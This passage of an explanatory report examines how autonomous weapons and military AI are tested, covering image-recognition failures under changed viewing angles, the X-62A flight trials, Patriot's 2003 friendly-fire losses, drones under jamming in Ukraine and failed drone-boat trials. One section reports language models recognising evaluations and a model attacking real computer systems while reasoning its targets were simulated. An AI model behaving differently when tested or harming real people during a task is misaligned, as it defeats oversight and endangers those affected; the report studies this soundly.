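Shaya also trained the network at some viewing angles and tested it at others, always with the same number of images per vehicle type. The network scored between 71% and 89% on held-out images from its training angles, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Adding training angles did not help because each angle got fewer images, though it might help developers who can get more images. In MSTAR's standard test, the training and test angles are only two degrees apart, which is another reason that 99% accuracy on that test is a poor guide to accuracy in battle.

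Researchers need suitable data to separate the effects of season and viewing angle. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) uses radar images of nine types of vehicle that a team at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics took in March and July 2022. One test changes the month but keeps the angle the same. Another uses images taken at 26 degrees for training and images taken at 31, 37 and 45 degrees for testing.

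A weapon's developers will seldom have pictures of every vehicle from every angle. Shaya simulated this by giving the network images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle but none of the other ten at that angle. With a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the network had no images of any type at that angle. The network misidentified 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30 types. Apparently it had learned that any picture from that angle must show one of the 30. It still scored 68.6% on the 30 types, so a tester who looked only at them would have missed the problem.

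The tank-hunting drone could fail in the same way. If its developers had overhead pictures of tanks but only side views of tractors, the model might label a tractor seen from above as a tank. Shaya's network had to choose one of 40 names, but a weapon's software could be allowed to answer "unknown". Shaya proposes a simple safeguard that doesn't require a better network. The software would compare the current viewing angle with the closest angle in its stored images of each candidate vehicle, and pass the decision to an analyst when the gap is large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst, so it would have to hold its fire.

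### Figures from military targeting software

Armed forces rarely publish such measurements for their own software. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports one case described by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. An experimental program had learned from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave the program data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

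The 90% was the program's own confidence in its answers, though people sometimes describe the result as a fall in measured accuracy from 90% to 25%. A recognition model usually attaches a confidence number to each answer, and the numbers are well calibrated if answers with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten. Developers check calibration on held-out data, so a distribution shift can spoil it as well as accuracy. A rule that a weapon may fire only above a certain confidence would then give much less protection than its designers expected. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it doesn't show which change caused the errors.

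The other well-known figures concern Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images. In early combat trials its software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported, as relayed by The Kyiv Independent, that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's figure dropping to around 30% in snow. The objects and images differed between the two reports, so the lower figures do not necessarily mean that Maven got worse. Judging whether snow reduces the software's accuracy more than people's would also require the soldiers' score in snow.

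Public reports since then have covered speed more than accuracy. In May 2026 GZERO Media (2026) cited the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. She also warned that the military was losing its ability to cross-check the results, but the report gives no error rate. The most detailed recent public measurements of performance under changed conditions therefore come from academic studies such as Shaya's, which used civilian vehicles and research networks, and classified software may perform better.

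Developers can retrain a model for new conditions, but they may lack the pictures they need. According to the Defense One article, pedestrians are much easier to photograph from every side than Russian or Chinese missiles. Many developers fill the gap with artificial pictures, but then they have to show that these are realistic.

### Checking a simulation against reality

Engineers can validate a flight simulator by giving it and the real aircraft the same commands from the same starting point and comparing the results. They should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept, and make the comparison with flights that they did not use to build the simulator.

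*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a simulator of the X-62A research fighter that engineers built from flight-test data. They fitted a simple mathematical model, including time delays, to the aircraft's behaviour in each flight condition they measured, then joined the models. Such a simulator should be most accurate near those conditions, and its accuracy covers only the aircraft's motion. A simulator that predicts a turn perfectly may still render a tractor in dust unrealistically, so engineers have to validate it separately for each use.

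Some gaps between simulation and flight have mundane causes. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor aircraft whose software learned by trial and error in simulation. The first real flights went badly, and the team could not tell whether the fault lay in the flight controller or in the component that located the target. To find out, they had the aircraft chase a virtual target, which was stationary in six runs and moving in eight. The controller flew much as it had in simulation, which pointed to the locating component as the cause.

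The flights still differed from the simulation. Each simulated run ended when the interceptor reached its target, but in the air the interceptor flew straight through the virtual target and then turned hard to find it again, which it had never needed to do in training. In earlier flights, the software had received data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained on 40 to 50. The team also suspected that a bad estimate of the target's position explained one result, but could not confirm this because they had not recorded the estimate during that flight.

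### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme has an unusually detailed public record of its move from simulation to flight. It started with a competition to find out whether AI programs, called agents, could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). One finalist's account, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), describes one-on-one fights in a detailed simulation of the F-16. Agents practised against simple programs from DARPA, each other and human pilots. In the August 2020 final, an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted it.

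Real flights followed in December 2022 aboard the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software could fly it. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported 12 flights in 16 days, shared between ACE and a programme on longer-range combat. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), ACE's programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

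The agents' ability to manoeuvre carried over from simulation to live flight, but their software needed a lot of work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the early simulations did not penalise an agent for overloading the aircraft's structure, so engineers added structural limits before the live flights. Without those limits, an agent could learn to win with turns that would break a real F-16.

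The ACE team kept changing its software throughout the flight tests. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports 21 flights in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts over 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight on average. The team sometimes revised flight-control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

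In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacking ones, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent at any time. During the earlier flights they switched between agents to compare them, and Hefron said they never had to take control from the AI. Kohler adds that nobody used the safety switch in the dogfights.

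This is a good record, but agents, pilots and "safety trips", which are software limits that keep the aircraft within its permitted manoeuvres and away from the ground and other aircraft, produced it together. The published accounts do not include how often the trips activated. The record also covers many versions of the software. Even if one version had flown all 21 flights, the zero-failure rule would support only a claim that a serious failure happens on fewer than about 13% of flights. Officials classified the dogfight results, so the public cannot tell whether the agents' advantage over human pilots in simulation carried over to real flight. Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the Test Pilot School, said there was no civil or military route for certifying machine-learning agents in flight-critical systems.

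Engineers can test the safety limits more directly than they can test the agents. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), human pilots flew the X-62A for a week with software that overrides dangerous commands, and tried to push the aircraft past its limits. The software completed all 14 planned test points.

Have Remy, a later project at the school, addressed the gap between simulation and flight during training. Students and Lockheed Martin engineers trained agents to dodge missiles in simple simulations whose details varied at random, in the hope that the real aircraft would fall within the range of variation. The best agents then advanced through more detailed simulations, and Aerospace America reports that at least five reached the final stage of about six live flights in autumn 2025. Most of their manoeuvres matched expectations, but one agent that needed to turn left rolled right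 and pushed the nose down, lifting the crew out of their seats. Crews took over whenever an agent had dodged the simulated missile, been hit by it or exceeded a safety limit.

Lockheed Martin said that over 100 test points showed robust transfer from simulation to flight. According to The Aviationist (2026), its engineers also reproduced the aircraft's real behaviour in simulation and then sent updated agents to the aircraft within hours. This is a sensible way to find and fix discrepancies, but independent testers would still need a figure for how closely the agents' flights matched the simulation, preferably from flights that engineers had not used to adjust it.

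Until recently the X-62A also lacked real sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed this among the aircraft's limits as a testbed, along with a lack of contested environments and uncooperative opponents. In April 2026 an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not how many the agent attempted, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. The flights tested whether the agent could follow a real sensor's data to a target, but not whether it could pick out an enemy aircraft among airliners. Nobody reported that the T-38 tried to deceive the sensor.

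### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a frontier language model often considered during testing that it might be in an evaluation. Models may also mistake real situations for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an Anthropic model tried to attack real people's computer systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. In replications, the model frequently reasoned that the people were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. A weapon that used such a model to plan missions might be more careful on a test range than in combat, or might treat real civilians as part of an exercise. Both findings concern general-purpose language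 models, and there appears to be no public evidence of a weapon recognising a test. A simple image-recognition network does not reason about its situation, although it can depend on features of the test range, as the MSTAR networks depended on the ground in the images.

### From laboratory scores to rates in combat

Laboratory tests, like searches for failures, are most conclusive when the results are bad. They are also useful for comparing two versions of a model, because testers can show both exactly the same pictures, but which version does better may depend on details of the training. On new surroundings, Shaya's ordinary network beat SARATR-X by 22.8% to 16.8%, but in the benchmark's official results SARATR-X was ahead by 19.5% to 16.5%.

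Researchers can also measure how sensitive a model is to a particular factor. When Shaya trained the network only on images at 15 degrees, it scored 88% on held-out images at that angle, 55% at 30 degrees and 22% at 60. To calculate overall accuracy, testers have to multiply each score by the share of encounters that will happen at that angle and add the results. If 80% of encounters happen at 15 degrees, 15% at 30 and 5% at 60, overall accuracy is about 80%. If enemy air defences change the approach routes and the shares become 20%, 30% and 50%, overall accuracy falls to about 45%.

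The network is the same in both cases. The shares come from the operational profile, which no laboratory experiment can supply. Testers would also have to assume that the 88% measured in the laboratory holds in the field at the same angle. The results for new surroundings suggest that it may not.

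## Live trials and what combat then showed

Live trials test the whole weapon outdoors, so they can show whether its laboratory results hold in the field, but testers still have to assume that the test range resembles the battlefield. Public records of both trials and combat exist for the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and for the drones that American companies have sent to Ukraine since 2022. Several of the drones met stronger jamming than their makers had planned for. Patriot's failures should have been less surprising, because earlier tests had revealed some of the same faults and the Army had not fixed them.

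### What a test range leaves out

Armies at war jam radio links and satellite navigation over whole regions, day and night. Doing the same in a test at home could disrupt airliners, phones and emergency services far beyond the test range. Civil authorities therefore limit where, when and how strongly the armed forces may jam, so tests are pushed to remote places and short time slots. Powerful jammers and their crews are also expensive, and a force may not want foreign intelligence services to record the signals of its best jammers.

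Civilians are even harder to include. Nobody can lawfully let an armed weapon search for targets among real people, so testers use mannequins and empty vehicles, or disarm the weapon and ask volunteers to walk about. A mannequin doesn't run for cover or help push a broken-down truck, and volunteers who know they are safe may not behave like frightened people. Testers could hire several hundred actors to fill a mock village, but a few days would be expensive and cover only a few of the situations that arise in a real village.

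Test teams appoint people to play the enemy. Safety rules stop them from firing at crewed aircraft, and secrecy rules may stop them from learning how the weapon works, which a real enemy could find out by capturing one. They usually have only days to look for a weakness, because range time is expensive, while a real enemy has months. Testers also have a scientific reason to limit changes in the opponent's tactics. If the tactics change on every run, nobody can tell whether a better result came from the weapon or from an easier opponent.

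Testers leave friendly aircraft out of live trials mainly for safety. Before a live missile shot, range officers clear other aircraft from the area, and aviation authorities close the airspace. Flying hundreds of friendly jets past the battery would be dangerous and very expensive. Testers can safely feed simulated aircraft to a real battery instead, but someone has to program them to fail in the ways that real ones do. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, call large tests of many systems working together "complex, costly, and slow". Both are former directors of the Pentagon's operational test office, whose resources the defence secretary cut by 80% in 2025. They warn that without such an office some flaws may appear only in combat.

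Tests are also short, because ranges charge by the day and can close their airspace only for a limited time. In a war, a battery may run for weeks. Some faults appear only after many hours of operation, such as the clock error that left a Patriot battery unable to track an incoming Scud missile in 1991.

The crew may tire before the machine does, but duty-hour rules and research ethics limit how far testers can exhaust people, and few programmes will pay several crews to watch an empty screen for a month. John Hawley, the Army psychologist whose account of Patriot's two modes appeared earlier, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an American general described a Patriot operator's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". That boredom is hard to reproduce in a trial, because a crew that knows it is being tested also knows that something is about to happen.

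Test crews can also make a weapon look worse than it is. Hawley (2007) found in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that poor crew preparation was among the most frequent reasons operational tests failed. If the crew has barely learned the new equipment, testers can't tell whether a bad result comes from the weapon or from the training.

### Patriot in Iraq

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. An engineer told Hawley that the manufacturer had adapted the logic for that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft that could be mistaken for missiles.

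The Army changed its practice in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. Crews reported some close calls with friendly aircraft. The following year, Hawley wrote a paper warning against reliance on automatic mode, but he "got nowhere" with the people who developed the system and its training.

In 2003, the United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries for the invasion of Iraq. The batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

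Late on 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the computer's criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

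The board found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a jet descending to land happened to fit them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault. Ground crew had found it working before the engines started. It later stopped replying, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen could not have known to use the procedures for aircraft without IFF. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the attack. The battery could not try the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters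 only through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew worked apart from headquarters and without the wider picture of the airspace, not that the machine worked without the crew.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. Hawley puts the decision time at under ten seconds, possibly because he counted from a later point. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

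An attempt to prevent another loss led to the second one. According to Hawley, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let the computer stay in automatic mode but prevented it from firing until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for a missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and its pilot became the third airman to die in the two incidents.

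An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The standby procedure had also changed the meaning of an order to get ready. That order normally comes before the decision to fire, but with the computer in automatic mode, giving it amounted to deciding to fire.

### What earlier Patriot tests had shown

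After the war, the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers, to examine Patriot's performance. The panel found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly and called this "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same thing. It was puzzled that nobody had ever found enough support to fix the problem. Hawley reviewed old reports and found that a series of operational tests had shown the computer misclassifying tracks. The other answers in this table are inferences from the published accounts of the two losses.

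| Cause | Could tests before the war have revealed it? |
|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft did not answer IFF queries | Yes, and exercises had |
| The computer mistook aircraft for missiles | Yes, and operational tests had |
| Crews did not catch the computer's mistakes | Probably, but nobody had checked whether they could |
| The missile criteria were too broad for Iraq | Probably, if testers had run friendly jets along landing routes, at least in simulation |
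| The Tornado's cockpit did not show the IFF fault | Yes, but in a test of the Tornado, not of Patriot |
| The battery lacked communications equipment and codes | Only if testers had thought of taking them away |
| Interference created a false missile track | Perhaps, with enough interference on the range |
| An order to get ready made a launcher fire | No, because commanders invented the standby procedure during the war |

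Crews might have compensated for the first two faults, and testers and developers had assumed they would, but Hawley found that nobody had ever tested the assumption. When tests showed crews struggling, people in the programme often dismissed the results as isolated training issues to deal with later, and mostly never dealt with them. Army test plans also classed soldiers' performance under support rather than system performance, which made it easier to set aside.

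After the war, the Army developed new software to correct many of the problems from Iraq and gave it an operational test in 2006. Hawley's team observed that friendly-fire incidents, and conditions that could cause them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Those who requested the software's release nevertheless mostly ignored the crews' problems in their request. A more realistic test would not have helped much, because this one had already revealed the problem and the people deciding on release gave it little weight.

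The Defense Science Board's figures also show how hard it is to observe a rare accident on a range. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine ballistic missiles Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. If testers had flown 500 friendly sorties in the same conditions, they would have had about a 2% chance of seeing at least one loss. To claim a lower rate than Patriot's under the zero-failure rule, they would have needed about 61,000 sorties without a loss.

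Testers didn't need to see Patriot shoot down a friendly aircraft to know that it might. Unanswered IFF queries and misclassified tracks are much more common than shoot-downs, so they appear in exercises of ordinary size. A programme can set limits on how often these warning signs occur and refuse to field the weapon until it meets them. This works only for accidents whose warning signs people have recognised. It might have prevented the loss of the Tornado, but probably not the misunderstanding over the launchers.

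### Drones under jamming in Ukraine

A person chooses the target for most drones in Ukraine, so they are not autonomous weapons, but they are still useful evidence because an autonomous drone has to navigate through the same jamming. There is much less documentation than for Patriot. No board of inquiry publishes the causes when a drone crashes, and Ukraine's armed forces told Reuters that information about the effectiveness of weapons is restricted.

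The American company Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that the first model struggled with Russian electronic warfare. One source said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt a flight plan. Anduril replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at first, and that a redesigned model delivered in December 2023 had solved them.

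Anduril also sent about 100 of its Altius drones, which can carry explosives, in 2023. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Sherwood News, reported that Russian jamming affected them too and that Ukrainian forces withdrew them from the battlefield. Britain has since supplied Altius drones to the Ukrainian Navy, and the British defence ministry says the navy is satisfied with them. Anduril said in a statement, quoted in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, that jamming early in the war had left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent.

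Public sources rarely include results from the trials these drones passed before leaving the United States, so it is hard to tell whether the trials left out jamming, included too little of it, or found a problem that the company thought it could fix later. The Patriot record shows that these explanations call for different remedies.

A trial in Alaska in June 2025 included jamming. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wanted cheap long-range attack drones that could find and hit targets while someone disrupted their navigation and communications. In *Jammed and confused*, Albon (2025) reports watching two American companies try. A drone from AV, formerly AeroVironment, repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. One from Dragoon flew past its target and burst into flames. By the end of the four-day trial, both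 companies' drones were landing closer to their targets, but neither company did as well as the DIU had expected. The official in charge said it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs.

These poor results were useful because the drones failed in Alaska before anyone relied on them in a war. The contrast with Ghost's first months in Ukraine suggests that ranges can reproduce at least some of the jamming that matters, if somebody pays for it and obtains permission. Shield AI went to Ukraine for such a test, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company's V-BAT surveillance drone passed rigorous Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024.

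### Guidance for the last stretch

Jamming gives developers a strong reason to automate the end of an attack. With autonomous terminal guidance, an operator typically flies the drone towards a target and marks it on the video. Software then tracks the marked object and steers into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person has chosen the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. But once the link is gone, the operator can't call off the attack if the software loses a tank behind some trees and starts following a tractor instead.

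It is well documented that drones can finish an attack in this way. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on an analyst from a drone regiment, describes the growing use of such drones after Russian jamming has cut the link. Evidence that drones also choose their own targets is newer and less detailed. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones over Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets, because a drone can steer itself to a fixed location without recognising anything there. The wreckage alone may not show whether a drone did this or selected a target itself.

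There are few public figures on how often terminal guidance hits the marked object, and even fewer on how often it hits something else. Crews have reason to count misses because each one wastes a drone, but they have much less opportunity to count hits on the wrong target because the video usually cuts out when the drone loses its link.

### The front line as a test range

Developers in Ukraine often treat combat as the test. Soldiers fly a drone, report what went wrong and soon receive new software or a new radio. Anduril says its engineers have worked beside Ukrainian units almost continuously, collecting data, sending updates and checking whether the updates helped. The US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) used a similar arrangement in the project it tested in Alaska. Two Ukrainian companies in that project were flying their drones in operations in Ukraine, and one had already met the test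 requirements in its contract.

Testing at the front exposes a weapon to real jamming, weather and enemy forces, so nobody has to simulate them. It is also quick, because if a new radio fails on its first ten flights there, the developers learn about the problem within a day.

Combat use is weak evidence that a weapon is safe. Soldiers choose the missions, so a drone with a reputation for failing in fog will fly mostly on clear days, and its record will overstate its reliability. Frequent updates also mean that few flights use the same version. People near the target bear the risk of software errors without having agreed to take part. Schmidt and Guertin suggest that front-line units could become "living testbeds", but add that experiments should be controlled and reversible. Attacks do not meet the second condition, even though developers can reverse a software update.

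Test results can also go out of date when the enemy adapts. Ukraine's National Guard turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio signal to jam. These now make up 70% of the drones it uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). A Russian jammer with an excellent record against radio-controlled drones is useless against them. Russian guided bombs also became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026). An older measurement of how well jamming protected a town would therefore now be too optimistic.

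Attackers can also use combat to collect data for their machines. Russia has sent dozens of jet-powered drones against Ukraine in daylight, although they are more effective at night. Analysts cited by Kryzhanivska think the daylight attacks are meant to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

### Failed trials in 2025

Several American trials of autonomous boats went wrong in 2025. In May, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, Anduril's control software. The boats rejected their commands, stopped in the water and became a hazard to other vessels, and personnel spent the night towing them to shore. This account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as quoted by the blog Law in Action. Four sailors criticised the company in an unusually blunt follow-up report. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely. Anduril, apparently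 referring to the same event, blamed a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed.

Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) describes two more accidents. In one, a BlackSea Technologies boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain was rescued from the water. A few weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California, and another struck it from the side and vaulted over its deck. One of the boats came from BlackSea and the other from its competitor Saronic.

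A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that human error and software failure combined to cause both accidents, including failures of communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. In the Patriot losses, equipment from different organisations also failed to work together. A supplier can miss such a fault even when it tests its own software thoroughly.

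The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the accidents. The Pentagon described its trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". After the collision, the DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product.

The boats have since done better. In July 2026, the Navy used the BlackSea model in its first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). A Saronic boat later rescued an F-16 pilot who had come down near the Strait of Hormuz. But neither event required a boat to decide by itself which vessel to attack.

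Anduril's aircraft had trouble too. In November 2025, according to an Air Force test summary obtained by Reuters, an Altius drone launched from a plane over Florida fell 8,000 feet to the ground, and a second spiralled down in a separate test. In January 2025, a Ghost X drone spun out of control near soldiers during an exercise in Germany. Anduril traced that crash to a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

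The company's general defence is that trials are supposed to produce failures. "We do fail … a lot," it said, and described the reported crashes as a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. Hart, who co-wrote a book with the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, also argued that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield.

This is right as an account of developmental testing. Engineers learn a prototype's limits by pushing it until it breaks, and a programme that never reports a failure may be avoiding difficult tests. Criticising every crash could encourage companies to run easier trials or hide the results.

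The defence is less convincing for a weapon already in use. When the two Altius drones crashed, the company had been supplying the type to Ukraine for about two years, had recently delivered a batch to Taiwan and was describing the drone as battle-ready. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced a further purchase worth up to $50 million. A fielded drone can still fail for harmless reasons, such as a problem with an experimental launcher, but buyers need to know whether the fault also affects the drones they already own.

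Estimating the crash rate also requires knowing how many flights succeeded. Anduril told Reuters that the crashes were isolated examples among hundreds of tests and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but did not give the results of those tests. Two crashes in 200 flights of the same version would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of flights end in a crash. Two in 10 would support only the claim that fewer than about 51% do. Reuters could not find out how many flights had failed, so the public cannot tell which case is closer.

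According to Anduril, thirteen Army units flew Ghost X for over 1,200 hours in a year, and one brigade made nearly 400 flights. The company says this brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without the drone. This comparison from an exercise is better evidence than an anecdote, but its meaning depends on how the evaluators measured effectiveness and whether the units were otherwise alike.

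Anduril also quotes the view that "an 85 percent solution" now is infinitely better than a perfect one that arrives too late. Whether that is true depends on what happens in the other 15% of cases. When a reconnaissance drone crashes in an empty field, its owners lose only the drone, but an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle harms other people. An army can therefore accept frequent crashes without accepting frequent attacks on the wrong targets.

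### Combat records as evidence

Combat records have a great advantage over trials because their conditions are those of real combat. But a record from one war may be a poor guide to another. *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight Is The Hard Part* (Altman, 2026) reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, made this point about drone boats in December 2026. Ukraine has used them very successfully in the Black Sea, close to its own coast. The US Navy would have to carry its boats across an ocean and keep them supplied, so it has to work out which of Ukraine's lessons apply.

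The bigger weakness is that combat records are usually incomplete, because armies and manufacturers publish successes. Shield AI, for example, reported that V-BAT flew more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets. The drone's ability to operate under that jamming is encouraging, but these figures do not show how many missions failed or how many identifications were correct. Similarly, if an army releases 50 videos of drones hitting tanks, the hit rate might be 50% if it launched 100 drones, or 5% if it launched 1,000.

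Air defence results are easier to count because the defenders can see most of what the enemy launches. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) analyses launches and shoot-downs over Ukraine through 2026. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported in September that Ukraine was shooting down just over half of Russia's jet-powered drones. Such figures are useful for following a trend, but they describe a whole defence, including its radars, guns, missiles and interceptor drones, so they can't be read as the success rate of any one weapon.

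Combat records go out of date. According to *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), Ukraine was getting closer to coping with Russia's older propeller-driven drones when Russia began to send more of the jet-powered ones, which fly faster and higher. Even a record of thousands of cases against the older drones is weak evidence about performance against the newer ones.

Even a full count can mislead if it is divided by the wrong total. In Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Hawley divided the two friendly aircraft lost by the 11 engagements by US units and got an unacceptable 18%. Divided by 41,000 sorties, the same two losses come to 0.005%. All three figures are correct.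 The missile record is relevant to a commander worried about missiles, and the 18% shows how far to trust the system when it fires. A pilot would ask about the 0.005%, although many of those sorties may never have come near a battery.

For questions of lawful conduct, the most serious gap is that attackers often don't know whom they hit. Suppose an army records 100 strikes by autonomous drones on vehicles but can identify only 60 of the vehicles. If two of those 60 were civilian, then between 2% and 42% of all the strikes hit civilian vehicles, depending on the other 40. The unidentified cases may differ from the identified ones, because smoke, darkness or a lost link may have made the target hard to see, and the software would have had trouble with the same things.

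In a trial, testers know which version flew, how many attempts it made and what every object on the range was, so they can count the wrong targets as well as the misses. But they don't know whether the range included the situations that matter. This suggests using combat to find those situations and trials to measure performance in them. After 2003, for instance, the Army changed Patriot training to include incidents like the two losses. Testers could likewise include jamming recorded at the front, or vehicles that drones have misidentified, in their trials.

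Armed forces could also make their combat records more informative by logging every launch with its software version, keeping the sensor data where the drone can transmit or store it, and investigating a random sample of attacks instead of only the famous ones. This would be expensive, and the evidence will often be unavailable. British investigators could reconstruct the loss of the Tornado because they had its data recorder, the wreckage and statements from the crew that fired, and because two allied governments wanted to know why their own people had died. If a drone that has lost its link destroys a tractor behind enemy lines, there may be no recording, no accessible wreckage and nobody on the attacking side who knows it happened.

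## Whether lawful and ethical conduct can be tested

Investigators would need a standard for judging which of an autonomous weapon's attacks were lawful, even if they could identify everyone it hit. Testers can come fairly close to a standard for distinction by counting how often the weapon mistakes civilians for fighters. Proportionality is harder because it weighs harm to civilians against military advantage, and experienced officers and lawyers disagree about how much harm is too much. Tests can expose conduct that almost everyone would call unlawful, but many realistic cases have no agreed answer to score the weapon against.

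### Turning legal rules into measurements

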